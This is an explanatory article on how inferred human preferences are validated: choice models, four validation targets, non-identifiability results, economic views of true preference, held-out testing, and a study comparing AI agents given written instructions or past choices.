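# What counts as ground truth when evaluating inferred human preferences

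## The four things an inferred preference is checked against

Preference inference means working out what people want from what they do or say. Nobody can observe a preference directly, so investigators rely on evidence such as purchases, survey answers, and choices between two chatbot replies. Psychologists, economists and AI developers have each built statistical methods that use such evidence to estimate what a person likes and how strongly.

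Evaluators can't observe people's preferences directly, so they check a method's estimates against stand-ins. Four are common: further choices by the same people, what those people say they like, what they stand by after thinking it over, and someone else's opinion. These can disagree even for the same person, so a method may match one and fail to match another.

### From a choice to a preference

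*People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, by Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017), opens with the example of Alice, who orders a boxed lunch that includes an eggplant sandwich. If no other box had eggplant, she probably likes eggplant a lot. If hers was the only box with a cookie, she may have wanted the cookie and cared little about the sandwich. Her order is the same in both cases, but what it suggests about her preferences depends on the boxes she turned down.

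Putting numbers on such reasoning takes a model of how preferences lead to choices. The usual one is a *random utility model*, in which each option has some value to the chooser (its utility) and better options win more often but not always. With two options, A and B, the standard formula is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(uA − uB)))

where uA and uB are the two utilities and exp is the exponential function. Suppose A is worth one unit more than B. Then exp(−1) is about 0.37, and the chooser takes A with probability 1/1.37, or 73% of the time. At equal utilities the figure is 50%. Only the difference counts, as Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of a course on training language models from human feedback, points out: adding the same amount to both utilities leaves every prediction where it was. Economists know the formula as the logit model and statisticians as the Bradley-Terry model, after a paper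 of 1952.

The randomness can arise even when people choose carefully. *The Child as Econometrician* (Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) gives the standard justification, in which the chooser always takes the option with the highest value, but part of that value comes from features an observer cannot see. Under a common assumption about how the hidden part varies, the observer's best prediction takes the logit form.

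Inferring a preference means running the choice model backwards, which Jern and colleagues call *inverse decision-making*. The observer starts with prior beliefs about what the chooser might like, asks how probable the observed choice would be under each possibility, and uses Bayes's rule to shift belief toward the possibilities that make the choice more probable.

Two choices from their first experiment, with invented numbers, illustrate the rule. Suppose every candy is worth 1 unit to a certain person. Offered one piece each of five kinds, X, A, B, C and D, she takes X one time in five. If X were worth 3 units to her, she would take it about 65% of the time. Seeing her take X therefore favors a value of 3 over a value of 1 by more than three to one. Now suppose she chooses between a bag holding X, A, B and C and a single piece of D. She takes the bag 95% of the time if X is worth 1 unit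 and 99% of the time if it is worth 3, so seeing her take it reveals almost nothing about X, because she may just want more candy.

### Who infers preferences, and why

Cognitive scientists study how ordinary people infer one another's preferences. In an experiment by Kushnir, Xu and Wellman, which Lucas and colleagues reanalyzed, a preschool child watched a squirrel puppet take five red discs out of a box of toys. The child then had two chances to pick the toy that Squirrel liked. On average, children picked the red disc 0.96 times out of two when the box held only red discs, and 1.67 times when just 18% of the toys were red discs, so that taking five in a row looked deliberate. A simple logit model, run backwards to infer preferences from choices, reproduced this pattern. Such a model has to match the child's conclusion, since the puppet has no preference.

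Economists want to predict how people will respond to changes that have not happened yet, and whether those changes would leave them better off. The economist Daniel McFadden recalled in Access Magazine that he tested his travel models by forecasting use of the San Francisco Bay Area's new rail system before it opened. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a more recent case from Denmark, which has long taxed new cars very heavily. The tax has varied so little that past behavior alone is a poor guide to what a cut would do, so Gillingham and colleagues estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax and simulated other rates. They found that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher one on fuel could make most citizens better off, raise more revenue and cut carbon dioxide emissions.

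Reward modelers, the third group, want a machine to do something that nobody can specify in code. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) give the example of a robot scrambling an egg. It is very hard to write a formula that scores the attempt from the robot's sensor readings, but a person watching can easily tell a better attempt from a worse one. In their experiments with simulated robots and Atari games, they showed people pairs of video clips one or two seconds long and asked which was better. They used the answers to fit a *reward model*, a neural network that gives each clip a score. The gap between two scores predicts which clip a person will prefer, much as the gap between two chess players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. The system then trained itself to earn high scores.

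Researchers then applied the same method to language models, with written replies instead of clips. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors to rank outputs and trained a reward model to predict which output the contractors would prefer. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, from the same course, describes preferences as what developers use "when there is no right answer", as when choosing the better of two poems.

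All three groups use versions of one formula, but for different purposes. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, contrasts an "inference culture" in economics, whose task is to understand the world, with a "control culture" in reinforcement learning, whose task is to act in it. An economist who infers the wrong preferences has failed even if the forecast is right. An engineer uses a reward model to produce good behavior, so a flaw in the model matters when the behavior suffers.

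### The four targets

A *validation target* is whatever an evaluator compares an inferred preference with to decide whether the inference is right. It serves as *ground truth* when the evaluator treats it as correct by definition for the purposes of a test, though it is usually less certain than that term suggests. Christiano and colleagues knew the true preference in some of their experiments, because they replaced the human with a program that always preferred whichever clip earned more points under the game's scoring rule. They could then measure the system's performance by that rule. For tasks with no scoring rule, such as a backflip, they had to judge the result by watching it. An evaluator working with actual people nearly always lacks such a rule too, and has to rely on judgment.

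*Held-out choices* are choices by the same person or population that were not used to fit the model. A good model of a shopper's taste, for example, should predict what the shopper buys next month. Predicting held-out choices is the working standard in much of machine learning. *From Weights to Words* (2026), which fits a preference model to people's judgments on problems such as moral dilemmas, aims to predict human judgments on new choices as accurately as possible. Economists call preferences inferred from choices *revealed preferences*.

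*Self-report* is what people say they prefer, or say they gave weight to, when asked. Economists call this *stated preference*. It is useful because a survey can cover situations nobody has faced yet and vary them at will, as Méango, Henry and colleagues (2025) explain in *Combining stated and revealed preferences, matched and unmatched*. But people do not always do what they say they would, which economists call hypothetical bias. Choices can mislead too. If hidden factors shape both a person's circumstances and their choice, the analyst may credit the circumstances with an effect they did not have.

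*Reflective endorsement* is what people stand by after an evaluator has shown them their choices, the principles involved or the consequences. Self-report omits this step. One argument for reflective endorsement is that choices can depend on things that should not matter. According to *Debiasing or regularisation?*, an article on the idea of "true preference" in behavioral economics, people's choices show systematic inconsistencies that nobody could plausibly treat as relevant to their welfare. A person who sees such an inconsistency in her own choices may no longer stand by some of them.

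*Third-party judgment* is an opinion about a person's preferences from someone else, such as an observer, a relative, an expert or a paid annotator. It is easily mistaken for one of the other targets. Ouyang and colleagues tested their models mainly on prompts from customers and had contractors rate the outputs. A contractor's rating is direct evidence of what the contractor likes, but a third party's guess about what the customer wanted. The target a set of labels belongs to therefore depends on whose preference the evaluator is making a claim about. The researchers were careful to describe their models as aligned to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and themselves.

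### One viewer, four scores

This invented example shows how much the targets can differ. On each of 10 evenings, Ana chooses between watching a comedy and a documentary, and she picks the comedy 7 times. When asked which she prefers, she says documentaries. Looking back over the list, she wishes she had watched the documentary on 4 of the 7 comedy evenings and is content with the other 6 choices. Her sister, who has not seen the list, guesses comedy for 8 of the 10 evenings.

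Two methods are fitted to Ana's viewing from earlier months. One always predicts comedy and the other always predicts documentary. Each gets a point whenever its prediction matches the target.

| Target | What the target contains | "Always comedy" | "Always documentary" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out choices | 7 comedies, 3 documentaries | 7 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Self-report | One answer: documentaries | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
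| Reflective endorsement | 3 comedies, 7 documentaries | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Third-party judgment | 8 comedies, 2 documentaries | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

Comedy is ahead on Ana's choices and her sister's guesses, but documentary is ahead on what Ana says and what she stands by. The documentary total in the reflection row is the 4 evenings she would change plus the 3 on which she chose a documentary.

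The formula doesn't settle the matter. Working backwards from Ana's choices, 7 comedies in 10, gives a utility difference of about 0.85 in favor of comedy, while working backwards from her verdicts after review gives the same difference in favor of documentaries. An evaluator who reported only one of these results would hide the conflict between them.

Several explanations fit the table. Ana may be tired in the evenings and reach for something easy that she later regrets. Or she may enjoy comedies but think that documentaries sound better when somebody asks. The totals also don't show how often her sister guessed Ana's choice correctly. Her sister's 8 is close to Ana's 7, but depending on which evenings they fall on, her sister could have been right on as few as 5 evenings or as many as 9.

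### Reliability and validity

Evaluators can check any of these targets for *reliability* (whether measuring it again gives the same result) and, separately, for *validity* (whether it is the right thing to measure).

The basic check for reliability is repetition. Jacobs and Wallach, in *Measurement and Fairness* (2019), define test-retest reliability as the extent to which measurements taken at different times stay the same, assuming that the thing measured has not changed. If Ana answers "documentaries" in March and "comedies" in April, she may have answered carelessly or her taste may have changed, and an evaluator cannot tell which from the two answers alone. Either way, a target that shifts between occasions limits the score any method can reach, and this limit is called the noise ceiling.

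A target can pass this check and still be the wrong one. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes annotators who must pick the more "helpful" of two chatbot replies. One annotator takes the word to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third actionable. The first may be sincere and give the same verdict every time, but the preference is about informativeness, and asking the same question again won't reveal that. Ana's sister could be in a similar position if she guesses comedy because of the films they watched together as teenagers, since her guesses would be consistent but years out of date.

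Validity is also harder to quantify. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on using language models as judges, follows Jacobs and Wallach in treating validity as a matter of degree with several components. One is whether a measurement agrees with other measurements of the same thing, and another is whether it predicts related facts that an evaluator can observe. Ana's self-report neither agrees well with her choices nor predicts them well, but it does agree well with her review of the list.

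If Ana and her sister repeated the exercise a month later and got the same figures, all four targets would look reliable, but the table would still be split two against two. Choosing among the targets requires a view of what "Ana prefers" means, which has long been disputed.

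## Deciding what the inferred preference is supposed to be

Suppose a developer reports that a method "recovers what viewers want" from their viewing history. Before anyone can test this claim, the developer has to say what it means. It might mean that the method predicts what a viewer will watch next, describes how she decides, or identifies which films would be good for her. It might also mean that a streaming service could safely let the method choose what she watches. Evidence for one of these claims can be irrelevant to another.

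### Four claims and the evidence for them

A claim about prediction is the easiest to test because the evaluator needs only held-out choices. It doesn't matter for this test that Ana regrets some of her comedy evenings.

Matching people's observed choices is not enough to support a claim about how they reason, because different ways of deciding can lead to the same choices. *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference* (Rubinstein and Salant, 2008) describes someone who chooses between two candidates by taking whichever file is on top, ignoring what is in it. When the files are in alphabetical order, he picks A over B, and an observer would conclude that he prefers A. Reversing the pile would expose the mistake, but more choices from alphabetical piles would not. The evaluator can also ask the chooser what he gave weight to. If the claim is about how people infer one another's preferences,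 the evaluator should compare it with observers' judgments, as in the squirrel-puppet experiment.

Claims about what is good for someone are harder to check. A person's choices are evidence of this only if they choose well, and their reports are evidence only if they know their own interests. Whether their reflection would settle the question depends on how one defines a true preference.

Whether an inferred preference is safe to act on depends on what happens when a machine acts on it. Lambert calls a reward model's accuracy "a proxy for a proxy", because developers train the model to classify preferences but care about the behavior of the system that learns from it. He points to a similar problem elsewhere in reinforcement learning, where a more accurate model of the environment can still lead to worse decisions. The evaluator therefore has to look at the behavior itself and needs some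 standard for judging it.

| Claim | What can test it | What the test leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The method predicts choices | Held-out choices | Whether the choices are good ones |
| It describes how people reason | Choices in conditions that separate rival explanations; self-report; observers' judgments, if the claim is about observers | Whether people know how they decided |
| It says what is good for someone | Reflective endorsement; choices made in good conditions; third-party judgment where the person cannot judge | What "good for her" means |
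| It is safe to act on | The behavior that results, judged by a standard | Which standard to use, and situations nobody has tried |

### Why choices alone cannot settle the matter

Two people at a snack counter usually take crisps over an apple:

- One likes crisps better and tends to choose what she likes.
- The other likes crisps less and tends to choose what he dislikes.

The choice formula from the previous section shows how exactly they match. Modelers often add a multiplier, β, for how reliably a person picks the better option:

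P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(uA − uB)))

At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always choosing the best option (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024, *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*). If crisps are worth one unit more than an apple to the first person, and her β is 1, she takes crisps 73% of the time. If crisps are worth one unit less than an apple to the second person, and his β is −1, he also takes crisps 73% of the time, because the two minus signs cancel. The same happens with every other pair of snacks, so watching them for longer would not help tell them apart.

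Rubinstein and Salant describe a person who has a clear sense of what makes her happy but, through some fault or a bad rule of thumb, always picks what makes her least happy. Her choices are consistent, so an economist can find a preference ordering that fits them, but that ordering will be the reverse of her own.

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove the much more general result that knowing what a person would do in every situation is not enough to determine what she wants. They model her as a reward function, which scores each action in each situation by how much she wants it, and a planner, which turns those wants into behavior and contains all her skill and biases. Any reward function fits her behavior if it is paired with a suitable planner. The proof is trivial, because the planner can ignore the reward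 function and produce the same behavior regardless.

The obvious response is to prefer simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation, and they show that three absurd explanations do very well on this measure:

- She wants nothing and just behaves this way.
- At every moment she wants to do exactly what she does, and succeeds.
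- At every moment she wants to avoid exactly what she does, and fails.

Whatever the simplest explanation that fits is, running its planner on its reward function generates her behavior. A few more lines of code turn that behavior into any of the three absurd explanations, so none of them can be much longer than the simplest one. A similar argument applies to the crisps. If we start from a sensible account of someone's wants and biases, we can reverse the sign of the wants and reverse the planner to match. This adds almost nothing to the program, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish liking from disliking.

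The result assumes a reasonable programming language, since one could rig a language to make any chosen explanation short. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones. They argue that it would have to include a lot of detail, such as why an irrelevant number sways what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The sign-reversal result does not depend on this conjecture.

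A wrong guess about a person's preferences can do great harm when an assistant acts on it. Drawing on a theorem by Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann show that if nothing is known about the planner, then whatever the assistant does, under some possible reward function it falls short of the best achievable result by at least half of the worst possible shortfall. This holds even when the assistant predicts the person perfectly, so a high score on held-out choices cannot show that a method is safe to act on.

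Assuming that people are rational rules out the perverse planner, but their choices still may not reveal their well-being, which can depend on the options they had as well as the one they chose. In *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, Kőszegi and Rabin give the example of someone who always shares when she can. She may share because she enjoys giving, or only because refusing would make her feel guilty, in which case she would be happier if the chance never came up.

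### What breaks the tie

Hardly anyone would find the second snacker plausible. The standard choice model excludes him by requiring β to be zero or more, which assumes that people tend to choose what they want. That assumption is very reasonable, but the choices can't establish it, because the reversed model fits them equally well.

Armstrong and Mindermann use the term *normative assumptions* for assumptions like these about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They point out that people often agree about what someone else wants and when that person is being irrational. Their theorem applies to human observers too, so this agreement must depend on shared assumptions that people did not learn from behavior alone.

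Looking inside the decision process can help, but it also requires assumptions. In one example, Alice has a strong poker hand and stays in against Bob, who has been betting very confidently. She may want the money and be relying on the odds, which favor her. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and be relying on his manner, which suggests he has the better hand. Her decision procedure would show which explanation is right, because it would calculate her chance of winning from the cards in the first case and from Bob's behavior in the second. But someone reading the procedure must already know which part of it represents "chance of winning", and the parts of a human brain aren't labeled.

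A small assumption about someone's preferences can be enough to infer a mistaken belief from their choices. Kőszegi and Rabin assume only that a woman values money equally whether a coin lands heads or tails. After three heads in a row, she turns down a bet that pays $120 on heads and $90 on tails, and takes one that pays $85 on heads and $120 on tails. With a fair coin, the bet she refused pays $105 on average and the one she took pays $102.50. When she has seen no flips, she chooses the $105 bet. She evidently thinks that tails is "due" after a run of heads, a mistake known as the gambler's fallacy.

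Now she bets for fruit. After three heads, she prefers four apples on heads and four oranges on tails to five oranges on heads and five apples on tails. She is giving up a piece of fruit to get the oranges on tails, which she wrongly thinks is more likely, so she must like oranges more than apples. An analyst needs the assumption about money to identify her mistake, and would find her choice of fruit hard to interpret without knowing about that mistake. *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (2008), by the same two economists, recommends the general method of learning a person's mistakes in a setting where their goal is obvious, then allowing for those mistakes where their goal is less clear.

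### Rival views of a true preference

How much an evaluator may assume depends on what a preference is, and economists, psychologists and philosophers have given quite different answers.

#### Nothing beyond choice

Paul Samuelson, who introduced the idea of revealed preference in 1938, wanted a theory of demand that did not rely on measuring anything in the buyer's mind. Gul and Pesendorfer (2005) defend a strict modern version in *The Case for Mindless Economics*. They argue that the job of economics is to predict choices, so evidence about the brain cannot confirm or refute an economic model. On this view, the snack-counter puzzle disappears, because "she likes crisps" means only that she takes them.

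This is enough for prediction, but it runs into trouble when economists say that one outcome is better for people than another. Rubinstein and Salant imagine a game in which two players do best if both play *a*, less well if both play *b*, and worst if they fail to match. If both are playing *b*, an economist will say they would be better off at *a*. But neither player controls the other's move, so neither ever chooses between those two outcomes, and no choice in the game reveals the preference. *How mindless is standard economics really?* makes the same argument against Gul and Pesendorfer, that standard economics has content no choice procedure could reveal.

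A defender can answer that economists should stop making claims about well-being and could instead study which arrangements people would agree to. That position is consistent, but it drops the claim about what is good for someone without finding a way to test it.

#### Choices made in good conditions

*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) keeps choice as the guide to welfare and asks what to do when choices conflict. Bernheim and Rangel record both the options and the circumstances, such as the time of the decision or which option was the default. One option counts as better than another only if the person never picks the other when both are available. Suppose Ana picks a documentary when she decides at noon and a comedy when she decides at eight in the evening. Then neither ranks above the other. Some people would trust her noon choice because she is further from temptation,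 and others would trust her evening choice because by then she knows how tired she is. Bernheim and Rangel write of cases like this that "choice patterns alone cannot resolve that controversy."

They do allow other evidence, but only to set aside choices where the person probably misunderstood her options. For example, American visitors to Britain are sometimes hit by cars because they look only to the left before stepping into the road, so their choice to step out doesn't show that they wanted to be hit.

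The approach requires identifying which choices to set aside, and recent evidence suggests that this is difficult. Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, call a choice improvable if a planner who had the same information, knew the person's goals and could optimize perfectly would choose differently. They compared three ways of detecting such choices in experiments with more than 4,000 people and 74,000 decisions. In a typical task, a participant chose between a sure sum and a chance of winning $30. The sure sum was a dollar above the gamble's average payout in half the tasks and a dollar below it in the rest, so a person who cared only about averages would take it 50% of the time. In the main experiment, participants took it 74% of the time. This caution could have been a preference or a mistake.

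The three methods gave conflicting answers:

- **Checking comprehension** gave no sign of a mistake. Participants took the sure sum in 75% of tasks where they had correctly described the odds and payoffs, and in 67% of tasks where they had not.
- **Looking for the same pattern in similar problems with no risk**, where one answer is objectively right, suggested that the caution was a mistake.
- **Asking people how confident they were** suggested that the *lack* of caution was a mistake.

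The researchers found serious faults in two of these. People often reported low confidence just because a gamble might not pay off, and the pattern in the risk-free problems was much weaker among participants who understood there was no risk. The comprehension check was more trustworthy, but it missed a substantial share of the plainly wrong answers in the risk-free problems.

Bernheim and Rangel have a partial defense, which is that an analyst who sets choices aside can report the results with and without them, so readers see how much depends on the exclusion. Reporting both does not help with someone who chooses badly in every condition. Dalton and Ghosal (2011), in *Behavioral Decisions and Welfare*, describe a drinker who gains 1 unit from alcohol and loses 2 from being drunk. When he decides, he treats his state of mind as fixed, so a drink always looks one unit better than no drink.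 He ends up at −1, although abstaining would have left him at 0. None of his other choices contradicts this one. A comprehension check would reveal the mistake if he really believed that drinking would not make him drunk, but not if he knew it would and chose as though it wouldn't.

In *How Are Preferences Revealed?*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues list five conditions that make people's choices more likely to diverge from their interests: passive choice, complexity, limited personal experience, third-party marketing, and decisions that play out over time. An evaluator can use the list to judge which choices to treat with suspicion, but not to determine what the person's interests are.

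#### What an informed and reflective self would want

Some philosophers define a person's good by what she would want if she knew more. Richard Brandt (1979) called a desire rational if it would survive repeated and vivid exposure to the relevant facts. Peter Railton (1986) asked what a fully informed version of a person would want for her as she actually is. In his example, a traveler who feels ill craves milk, not realizing that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. His informed self would want him to drink clear fluids.

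This view can explain what is wrong with the drinker's choice, which the drinker's choices alone could not. But it is hard to use as a target because nobody can interview a fully informed self. Evaluators have to rely on actual people who have thought for a while, some of whom revise their choices. Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that reflection reliably leads to a single answer. They cite 1974 work by Slovic and Tversky, who found that people disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known puzzle about gambles, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

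A defender of the view can say that reflection is supposed to change your mind when you hear a good reason. The view would have a more serious problem if hearing the same facts and arguments in a different order changed what the same person finally settled on wanting. Evaluators should test for this before they treat reflective answers as ground truth.

This view is closer to the economists' than it looks, because both treat the informed person's judgment as final. Bernheim and colleagues discuss the claim that people drink too many sugary drinks because they care too little about their health. Evidence can show that someone overlooked or misjudged the risks. But if she fully understands them and still thinks the drinks are worth it, no further fact can prove her wrong.

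#### No inner rational self

Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden argued in 2016 that much of behavioral economics pictures a person as a rational agent trapped inside an error-prone psychological shell. Removing the errors should then reveal the agent's true preferences. They see no psychological evidence that such an agent exists. A diner might take cake when cake is at the front of the counter and fruit when fruit is, without making an error of reasoning on either day. Perhaps she felt like cake when she saw it, and has no deeper ranking of the two for an analyst to recover.

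The woman betting on coin flips is the best counterexample. Her choices also shift with something irrelevant, but they shift because of a false belief about coins, and correcting for that belief reveals which fruit she likes. So the objection is much weaker when an analyst can name the mistake than when he can point only to inconsistency. An evaluator who calls a choice an error should be able to say what the person got wrong. If he can't, the person may have no settled preference between those options.

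#### Preferences built when someone asks

The psychologist Paul Slovic and others have argued that people often construct a preference while answering a question. In experiments he ran with Sarah Lichtenstein, many people chose a bet with a good chance of a modest prize over one with a small chance of a large prize, yet put a higher price on the bet they had turned down. They paid more attention to the odds when choosing and to the prize when pricing.

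If that is right, a single score for each option can mislead. Lambert notes that developers justify such scores with a theorem by von Neumann and Morgenstern, which requires, among other things, that a person can compare any two options and that her preferences never form a cycle. He thinks essentially none of the theorem's conditions hold for the data used to train reward models, because preferences drift during labeling and depend on framing.

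A constructed preference is still predictable if the person forms it in much the same way each time, and Bernheim and Rangel observe that choices are coherent to a substantial degree. But an evaluator has to specify how the preference was elicited. "People prefer reply A" has to become "people prefer reply A when they see both replies side by side and answer this question", and the evaluator cannot assume that evidence gathered one way holds for another.

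#### The wrong target for AI

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept much of this and conclude that AI systems should not aim to match preferences at all. People's preferences change over time and conflict across contexts, and a theory of how to satisfy them does not determine which ones are acceptable. They propose that a system should instead meet the standards that suit its social role, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards. They still think learned rewards can be appropriate for narrow tasks where people are willing to weigh their values on a single scale.

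The proposal matters most for the claim that an inferred preference is safe to act on. A user might want help writing threatening messages to a former partner. A model could infer this preference correctly, and the user might stand by it after long reflection, but a good assistant would not act on it.

One objection is that somebody still has to decide what a good assistant does, and any agreement about it will rest on what people choose, say or endorse. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recognize this problem and look to agreements that people with different values could all accept. Evaluators would still need people's judgments as evidence, but they would ask which of two replies a good assistant should give rather than which one someone likes better. A person can sincerely answer those two questions differently.

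## Testing predictions against choices the method has not seen

Held-out choices are enough to test a claim about prediction, but the evaluator has to decide which choices to hold out and what to compare the score with. Either decision can change which method ranks first.

### What to hold out

A method needs a different test for each kind of choice it is meant to predict. A streaming service with Ana's viewing history might want to predict her choice between two new films, her choices next month, the choices of a subscriber who joined this morning, or those of viewers in another country.

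| Held out | What the method has seen | What a good score supports |
|---|---|---|
| Items | The same people choosing among other options | It can predict these people's choices among similar new options |
| Occasions | The same people's earlier choices | It can forecast these people over that stretch of time |
| People | Other people's choices | It can predict a newcomer nobody has observed |
| Contexts | Choices from other populations or settings | It can cope with the kinds of change that the test included |

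Which of two models predicts better can depend on whether the forecasts use the person's earlier choices. Hess and van Cranenburgh (2025), in *Model fit vs prediction performance*, used 11,022 trips that a phone app had recorded for 373 people, who traveled by car, bus, rail, taxi or bicycle, or on foot. Their models included a plain logit, which gives everyone the same tastes, and a mixed logit, which lets tastes vary from person to person. The mixed logit fitted the trips used to estimate it far better. But for travelers whose trips had not been used to estimate either model, it assigned an average probability of 0.739 to the mode they actually took, compared with 0.778 for the plain logit. The mixed logit predicted better once the forecasts could draw on a traveler's own earlier trips.

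A simple case from the same paper helps explain this. Suppose half of all commuters take the bus on 90% of days and the other half on 10% of days. For a commuter whose past trips are unknown, a model that includes the two types gives the bus a probability of 50%, the same as a model that treats everyone alike. But it gives an 82% probability that a commuter makes the same choice on two days, while the simpler model gives 50%. The two-type model is therefore no better at predicting a commuter's first trip, but much better at predicting the tenth once the first nine are known.

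This would explain a tie on people the model has not seen, but the mixed logit lost. Hess and van Cranenburgh attribute the loss to a wrong assumption about why a person's choices resemble one another. People usually travel home the way they went out, if only because they have to bring the car back. The mixed logit can attribute this repetition only to stable tastes, so it can exaggerate how much people differ, which makes its predictions for new people worse.

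Researchers can also hold out an entire group of participants. Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022) did this in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, using data on the sure sum that people considered as good as a given gamble. When the training and test data came from the same group, two flexible machine-learning methods slightly outperformed standard economic models in most groups. When the test data came from a new group, the economic models were more dependable. One of them was cumulative prospect theory, which models how people distort probabilities and weigh gains against losses. Its error was mostly between 1.02 and 2.62 times the lowest achievable in the new group, compared with 1.02 to 6.42 times for a random forest, one of the machine-learning methods.

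The random forest's poor predictions were due more to the new gambles than to the new people. When Andrews and colleagues looked only at groups that had faced the same gambles, all the methods did about equally well. An evaluator who holds out people should therefore check whether the items also changed.

The test choices must also stay hidden from the method. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) lists several ways they can leak into training. Near-copies of one record can end up in both the training and test data, or a model can use information from after the choice it is supposed to predict. More subtly, researchers can look at the test score, adjust the model and test again, which lets the test data shape the model.

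The usual shortcut with preference data is to split all the choices at random, which puts the same person's choices in both the training and test sets. *Modeling Stated Preference for Mobility-on-Demand Transit* (2018), a comparison of machine learning with logit models, split its travel survey this way and noted that earlier studies commonly did too. This is harmless if the claim concerns those same travelers, but if it concerns the public, a flexible model could score well by identifying a person from her age and income and repeating her usual choice.

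### What to compare the score with

If 80% of people choose option A, a method that always predicts A is right 80% of the time without using any information about individuals. The minimum baseline is therefore to always predict the most popular choice. The next baseline is the same method without the personal data, which shows how much those data contribute. The comparison should also include an established model, since a new method may only capture patterns that the established one already captures.

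*Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) describes a prediction competition that shows why the established model matters. Teams used data on 210 choices between lotteries to predict how often people would pick each option in 60 new ones. The organizers published the new problems only after the deadline, so nobody could tune a model to them. They also published two baseline models for entrants to beat.

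The competition's organizers scored the 20 entries by the "equivalent number of observations", which is roughly how many people one would have to watch before their average choice predicted the next person's choice better than the model did. The winner, which combined machine learning with psychological theory, scored 23.7. The only entry with no behavioral theory scored 15.2 and came 16th. The second-place entry used no machine learning and scored 22.7. Its gap from the winner was too small to distinguish from luck, so the results don't show that adding machine learning to theory improved predictions.

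A score also needs an upper limit for comparison, because people do not always repeat their own choices. A later section covers how to measure this inconsistency.

### Counting hits or scoring probabilities

Accuracy is the share of choices a method predicts correctly. It doesn't measure how confident the predictions were. Ana chose a comedy on 7 of her 10 evenings. A method that forecast a 70% chance of comedy every evening and one that forecast 99% would both score 7 out of 10, because both favor comedy every time.

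The *log-likelihood* separates them. It adds up the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to each thing that happened, so a perfect score is 0 and worse forecasts are more negative:

- **70% comedy:** 7 × ln(0.7) + 3 × ln(0.3) = −6.1
- **99% comedy:** 7 × ln(0.99) + 3 × ln(0.01) = −13.9
- **50% comedy, a coin toss:** 10 × ln(0.5) = −6.9

The overconfident forecast is more accurate than the coin but has a much worse log-likelihood, because it gave only a 1% probability to the choices made on three ordinary evenings. It would also mislead anyone planning for total demand, since it implies 9.9 comedies in 10 evenings when the true number was 7.

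Accuracy suits a system that must pick one option and act on it. Log-likelihood suits a forecaster who needs the odds, although a single very confident error can outweigh all the other predictions. Reporting more than one measure guards against this, and the score on unseen people should be reported alongside the fit. The mixed logit beat the plain one by 986 points of log-likelihood on the trips used to estimate it. In a second dataset, on choices between vaccines, a similar model led by 1,475 points on the choices used to fit it. For respondents it had not seen, its average probability was no better than the simpler model's, and its log-likelihood was only marginally better.

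### Choices against written instructions

People increasingly give AI agents written instructions about what they want. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) used held-out choices to test whether an agent learns more from these instructions or from a person's past decisions.

Their 267 subjects each chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. Then, while still able to consult those choices, each wrote a prompt telling an AI agent how to choose for them. Finally, they made 13 new choices, which served as ground truth. The researchers gave one copy of Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, the subject's first 13 choices and gave another copy the prompt. Each copy then predicted the subject's new choices. A copy's *match rate* is the share of those choices it predicted correctly.

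Subjects had money at stake throughout. For the bonus, the researchers drew one of four sets of decisions (three made by AI agents, one by the subject) and paid out one lottery from it. A careless prompt or choice could therefore cost a subject money. But the researchers did not tell subjects that their last 13 choices would be the benchmark. Subjects who knew might have tried to make an agent look accurate by sticking to their prompt or repeating their earlier pattern, and the ground truth would then have depended on what it was supposed to test.

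| What the predictor had | Average match rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the subject | 65% |
| Two easy choices | 68% |
| The subject's own prompt | 71% |
| A prompt that the AI wrote from the subject's 13 choices | 73% |
| The subject's 13 choices | 74% |
| The same 13 choices, used to fit an expected-utility model | 75% |

Agents given a subject's choices beat agents given her prompt by three points, a gap too large to put down to chance. An agent that knew nothing about the subject already matched 65% of the new choices, so her prompt added six points and her choices added nine. Ellis and Huang also fitted expected utility, the textbook model in which a person weights the value of each prize by its probability. With a single attitude to risk for each subject, it did as well as a frontier language model at the top of the table.

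An agent that saw just two of a subject's decisions matched the prompt's performance, provided the two were informative. When both decisions were on easy questions, where nearly everyone agrees, the agent reached only 68%.

Ellis and Huang attribute most of the gap to the difficulty of putting preferences into words. When Claude wrote a prompt from a subject's 13 choices, under the same instructions the subject had received, the match rate rose to 73%. This was statistically indistinguishable from the rate when the agent received the choices themselves, so text can carry the information. Claude's prompts were also more than six times as long as the subjects'. But the result depends on the writer. When the researchers repeated the exercise with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, its prompts reached 71%, no better than the subjects' own. Given Claude's prompts, GPT-5.4 reached 74%.

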